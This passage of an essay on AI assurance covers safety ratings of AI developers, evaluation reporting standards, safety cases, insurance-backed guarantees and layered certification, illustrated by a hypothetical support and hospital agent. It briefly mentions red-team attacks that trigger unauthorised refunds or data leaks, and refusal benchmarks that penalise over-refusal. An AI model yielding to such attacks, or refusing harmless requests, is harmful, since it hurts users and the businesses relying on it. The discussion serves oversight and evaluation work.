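| Overall grade and score | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | D+ (1.32) | D- (0.88) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C- | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D+ | D |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has a lower overall grade than Meta but a higher one for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use. The overall grade would mislead a buyer who cared mostly about current harms. Publishing the numerical scores also helps, because companies with the same grade can have different scores. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, but OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01.

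The index has the weaknesses of any outside assessment. It relies on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and the institute assumes that official company reports are truthful. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a reader can't distinguish a C that everyone agreed on from the average of an A and an F. A developer could raise some grades by writing more; for example, one of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's survey. But the institute doesn't need a company's permission to grade it, so a weak company can't avoid a bad grade by declining to apply.

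A different Safety Index appeared on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a single score, built from five tests, for how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. If the score ignored harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come top. The score doesn't cover bias, manipulation, data privacy or how a company is governed. Because the two Safety Indexes measure different things, the same developer could do well on one and badly on the other without either being wrong.

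### Why ratings disagree

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records also disagree, and economists have measured the causes. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Companies don't pay for these ratings, so ratings shopping can't explain the disagreement.

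Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement accounted for 56%. For example, one agency might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits over labour practices. Differences in scope, such as whether to consider lobbying at all, accounted for 38%. Differences in the weights agencies gave each category accounted for the remaining 6%.

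If AI ratings follow the same pattern, certifiers could agree on exactly how much a leaked address matters relative to a wrongful refund and still disagree about most products. Assessors may cause part of the measurement problem. Companies that an agency scored highly in one category tended to score highly in its other categories, and this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An assessor impressed by an AI developer's paperwork might likewise judge its test results generously.

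The main analysis uses 2014 data, and sorting indicators into categories takes judgement, but the results were similar with 2017 data and with another classification. These results don't imply that everyone should adopt one rating. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings contain useful information despite the noise, and that standardising them would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. A standard way of describing each measurement would avoid that danger because assessors could keep improving their tests. It would also let readers see why two results differ.

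### Reporting how a test was done

A test of virology skills shows how much such a description can matter. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked the same models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would have missed an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. The example comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

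All three had helped to write a standard for such reports, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The criteria include giving an example question, naming the exact model version, saying which safeguards were on, and stating what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. STREAM grades the report, so a clear account of an alarming result would score well.

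Reed and colleagues applied the standard to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports from spring 2025, which predate it. All three reports fell short on the same seven criteria, including those on example questions and on what would disprove the conclusions. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

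*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader checklist, covering who the auditors were, what they assessed and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on an item and 2 for a thorough account. The reports were weakest on the details a reader would need to judge the auditors' independence. They averaged only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the auditors, compared with 1.25 for what the auditors assessed.

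Like STREAM, the checklist rewards candour. A report could get full marks for the item on review by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. A report can also recommend improvements to the system, as does the template proposed in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found early signs that it could identify problems specific to each.

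### Arguments instead of scores

Even a well-described test leaves a reader to work out why its result should mean that a product is safe. A safety case states the reasoning, as a structured argument with its evidence. Suppose Brightdesk claims that unauthorised refunds will cost a shop at most $10,000 a year. Its argument has three steps:

1. Attackers will make at most 5,000 attempts a year, according to the shop's records.
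2. At most 2% will succeed. In the retest 2 of 400 did, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8%.
3. Each success costs at most $100, because the payment software blocks larger refunds.

When Brightdesk adds its store-credit tool, the third step fails, because an attacker can now ask for credit instead of a refund. The first two steps may still hold, and a reader can see what needs checking again.

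Safety cases also help with failures too rare to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent leaks data less than once in 100,000 conversations, a tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a leak. It may be easier to show that the agent has no access to other customers' records. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose AI system safe, because people can use it in an unlimited number of ways. The code it proposes for safety research therefore aims to make claims easy to inspect and challenge rather than certify systems.

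A long argument can be weaker than it looks. If three steps each have an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. The developer also chooses the claim, and a perfect case about refunds would not cover false statements about shop policy. Few buyers could find a weak step in the argument themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify most or all of a company's safety case at level 2, and every important part at level 3.

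### Results that expire

A certifier can put an expiry date on a result, but the date only roughly predicts when an AI system will change. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They propose occasional deep reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of settings that change daily. Staufer and colleagues suggest similar triggers, including substantial further training, new components and a new use for the system.

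If Brightdesk changes its agent every week and one change in ten invalidates the test results, it will need about five retests a year, costing $40,000 at $8,000 each. To avoid that cost, Brightdesk might describe a major change as a minor one. A certifier could catch some of these false descriptions by comparing a statistical fingerprint of the model it tested with one of the model customers use, a method that Brundage and colleagues include at level 2.

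Strict expiry rules could also make products less safe. If fixing a security flaw cancelled the badge, Brightdesk might delay the fix. A certifier could let urgent fixes go live after a short automated test and do the full retest later.

### Guarantees and insurance

A developer can also show confidence in its product by promising to pay if the product fails. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance each year of causing a failure that triggers a $100,000 payment, and a careless one has a 20% chance. The promise costs the careful developer $5,000 a year on average and the careless one $20,000. If the promise brings in $15,000 of extra business a year, only the careful developer will make it, so shops can infer quality from the promise alone.

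Now suppose an insurer takes over the whole promise without inspecting either developer. If the two types of developer are equally common, it charges both $12,500. Both can afford the promise, so it doesn't help shops tell them apart. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models professional firms that use AI, such as radiology practices, and proves that a promise like this costs good and bad firms the same if the firm keeps none of the risk and the insurer does no monitoring.

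Either remedy makes the promise cost the careless developer more than the careful one again. If developers must pay half of any claim and the insurer still charges both the average price to cover the other half, the promise costs the careful developer $8,750 and the careless one $16,250. If the insurer takes all the risk but inspects well enough to identify 60% of developers correctly, and charges the rest the average price, the expected costs are $8,000 and $17,000. In both cases, the promise is worthwhile only for the careful developer.

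More insurance doesn't by itself make a guarantee better at distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. A developer with $50,000 of its own money can back a $50,000 guarantee, which costs a careless developer $7,500 a year more than a careful one. With another $450,000 from an insurer that doesn't inspect, the developer can guarantee $500,000 but bears only a tenth of the risk, so the difference is still $7,500. If the insurer could always tell careful developers from careless ones, the difference would be $75,000. To judge a large guarantee, a buyer therefore needs to know how much the developer itself would lose and whether the insurer inspected it.

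Bauer's numbers are illustrations, not estimates. His model shows only that a promise can separate good firms from bad ones, and there may also be a second outcome in which no firm makes the promise. Guarantees work only for failures that customers can prove, such as wrongful refunds.

Insurers can change behaviour as well as reveal it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial property who fitted new roofs to get lower premiums, but it also warns that AI failures may not be independent. Most roofs fail separately, whereas one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once.

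### One agent and three readers

No single format suits every reader, but a certifier can layer several, as NIST did on a smaller scale with its label and link. Suppose Brightdesk adapts its agent for hospitals. The new version answers patients' messages, changes appointments, explains bills and refers urgent symptoms to a nurse. Its badge reads: "Passed privacy and booking tests. Not approved to handle urgent symptoms alone. Version 4.2, expires 28 February 2027."

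The badge links to a one-page profile, which shows that Brightdesk chose the certifier and paid it $60,000, and that the results lapse early if Brightdesk changes the underlying model or adds a tool. The uncertainty column gives the range of true failure rates consistent with the test, at 95% confidence.

| Attribute | Failures in the test | Uncertainty | Strength of evidence | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
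| Keeps other patients' data private under attack | 1 in 1,000 | 0% to 0.6% | Certifier's own attacks | Voice calls |
| Refuses unauthorised changes to appointments | 0 in 600 | 0% to 0.6% | Brightdesk's tests, a fifth of them repeated by the certifier | Staff accounts |
| Passes urgent symptoms to a nurse | 12 in 400 | 1.6% to 5.2% | Certifier's own tests | Languages other than English |
| Explains bills correctly | 30 in 300 | 7% to 14% | Certifier's own tests | Insurance disputes |
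| Responds to incidents | Procedure exists | Unknown | Documents only | Whether staff follow it |

The third layer is a full report, which the certifier shares under a confidentiality agreement. It contains the transcripts, the safety case and the method that produced the one data leak.

A hospital expects 500 urgent messages a year. If the test messages resemble real ones, the agent would miss about 15 of the 500, and perhaps as many as 26. With only the profile, the hospital would buy the agent but restrict it to bookings and bills. The full report shows that in 9 of the 12 failures, the patient had mentioned the symptom in the middle of a question about a bill, so the restriction would not have prevented those failures. The hospital therefore buys the agent without the restriction, has separate software flag any message that mentions a symptom, and has a nurse read those first.

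**An insurer** covers data leaks at 40 hospitals that use the agent. It thinks each has a 2% chance of a $200,000 claim this year. If the leaks are independent, it expects to pay $160,000 and is very unlikely to pay much more than $1 million. If the same attack works everywhere, the average is still $160,000, but there is a 2% chance of losing $8 million. The insurer can't tell from the profile which case applies. The report's account of the leak shows the attack would work at any hospital, so the insurer refuses cover until Brightdesk fixes the flaw, and makes Brightdesk pay part of any later claim. It ignores the billing errors because its policy doesn't cover them.

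**A regulator** compares the profiles of 30 such agents and notices two things that pass-or-fail badges would not have shown. Nobody has tested whether the agents recognize urgent symptoms described in Spanish, although many patients write in it, and the agents tested by one certifier miss far fewer urgent messages than the rest. Those agents may be better, or the certifier may be using easy messages. The regulator requires all developers to test in Spanish and has another team repeat some of that certifier's tests.

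### What buyers can ask for

A buyer can put much of this in a contract. The buyer can require the profile and scope statement, require notice before the developer changes the model or adds a tool, and reserve the right to suspend the agent if its credential lapses. It can ask for logs that let it count failures itself, and make the developer pay the first part of any loss. It can also require a list of every safety assessment of the product in the past two years, including any the developer abandoned, with a penalty if the list is incomplete.

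A small clinic has little power to negotiate such terms, but a trade association could write standard clauses for its members. Governments are large buyers too, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence.

A contract binds only the people who sign it, so a buyer can't use one to learn about a failed test from a developer it never dealt with. A certifier that published failures on its own might lose applicants to rivals that kept them quiet. A regulator can require every certifier to publish failures.

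### What only regulators can require

A certifier that **publishes failures** has to include withdrawn applications. Suppose 100 developers apply for a credential, 60 pass, 10 fail and 30 withdraw after seeing early results. The certifier's pass rate is 86% if it counts only completed assessments, but 60% if it counts all applications. A public register of applications would show both figures.

Regulators can also **assign auditors**, as the Gujarat experiment did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, oversee them and match them with developers. Fees from participating companies would fund the audits. Participating developers couldn't choose a lenient auditor, but joining would be voluntary, so developers with the most to hide might stay out unless the law or large customers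 required them to join.

Proposals differ on who should have these powers. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes some that rely on private verification organisations, and others that would create a single independent testing body, have a government office approve systems before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies. Competing private assessors may become lenient to win business, while a single body's blind spots would affect every product it tested.

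**Back-checks** need someone with the authority to repeat any certifier's work. If a certifier issues 50 reports a year and five are false, someone who repeats the tests behind 10 randomly chosen reports has a 69% chance of including at least one of the false ones.

Finally, a regulator can commit to **moving thresholds**. A 1% limit on the attack success rate allows ten times as many successful attacks if attackers make ten times as many attempts. The regulator could instead limit expected harm and tighten the permitted rate as use grows. Announcing the rule early would give developers time to prepare. Basing it on harm rather than on the best current products would give them less reason to hold back improvements.

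### Secrets, small firms and reluctant applicants

Developers have good reasons to keep some results confidential, but they can still publish something about them. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave sensitive details out of a public report if it gave them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and published that body's statement about them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing outsiders a redacted report and showing the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. In the hospital example, the public would learn that an attack had succeeded, but only people who needed to fix the problem or price the risk would learn how it worked.

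Someone other than the developer should decide what is too dangerous to publish, because a developer could hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about hazardous information. A certifier could also set a deadline for fixing a vulnerability, keep the attack secret until the developer fixes it, and then publish the details.

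The cost to small firms is harder to avoid. Even the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme would cost a start-up with $2 million in yearly revenue 15% of that revenue, compared with 0.003% for a company with $10 billion. Requiring such audits of everyone could leave the market to the largest developers. But the scheme is for companies that build the most advanced models, and a start-up that rents one of those models could rely partly on its supplier's audit. If 300 start-ups shared the cost of a $600,000 audit, each would pay $2,000, plus the cost of testing the tools and instructions it had added.

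More detail may also discourage developers from applying, as the models of voluntary certification predict. To attract more applicants for low-risk products, a certifier could use an honors scheme, which reports exact scores for the highest results and a plain pass for lower passing results. For an agent that handles urgent medical messages, a regulator could make the assessment compulsory, so that a developer couldn't avoid a poor result by not applying.
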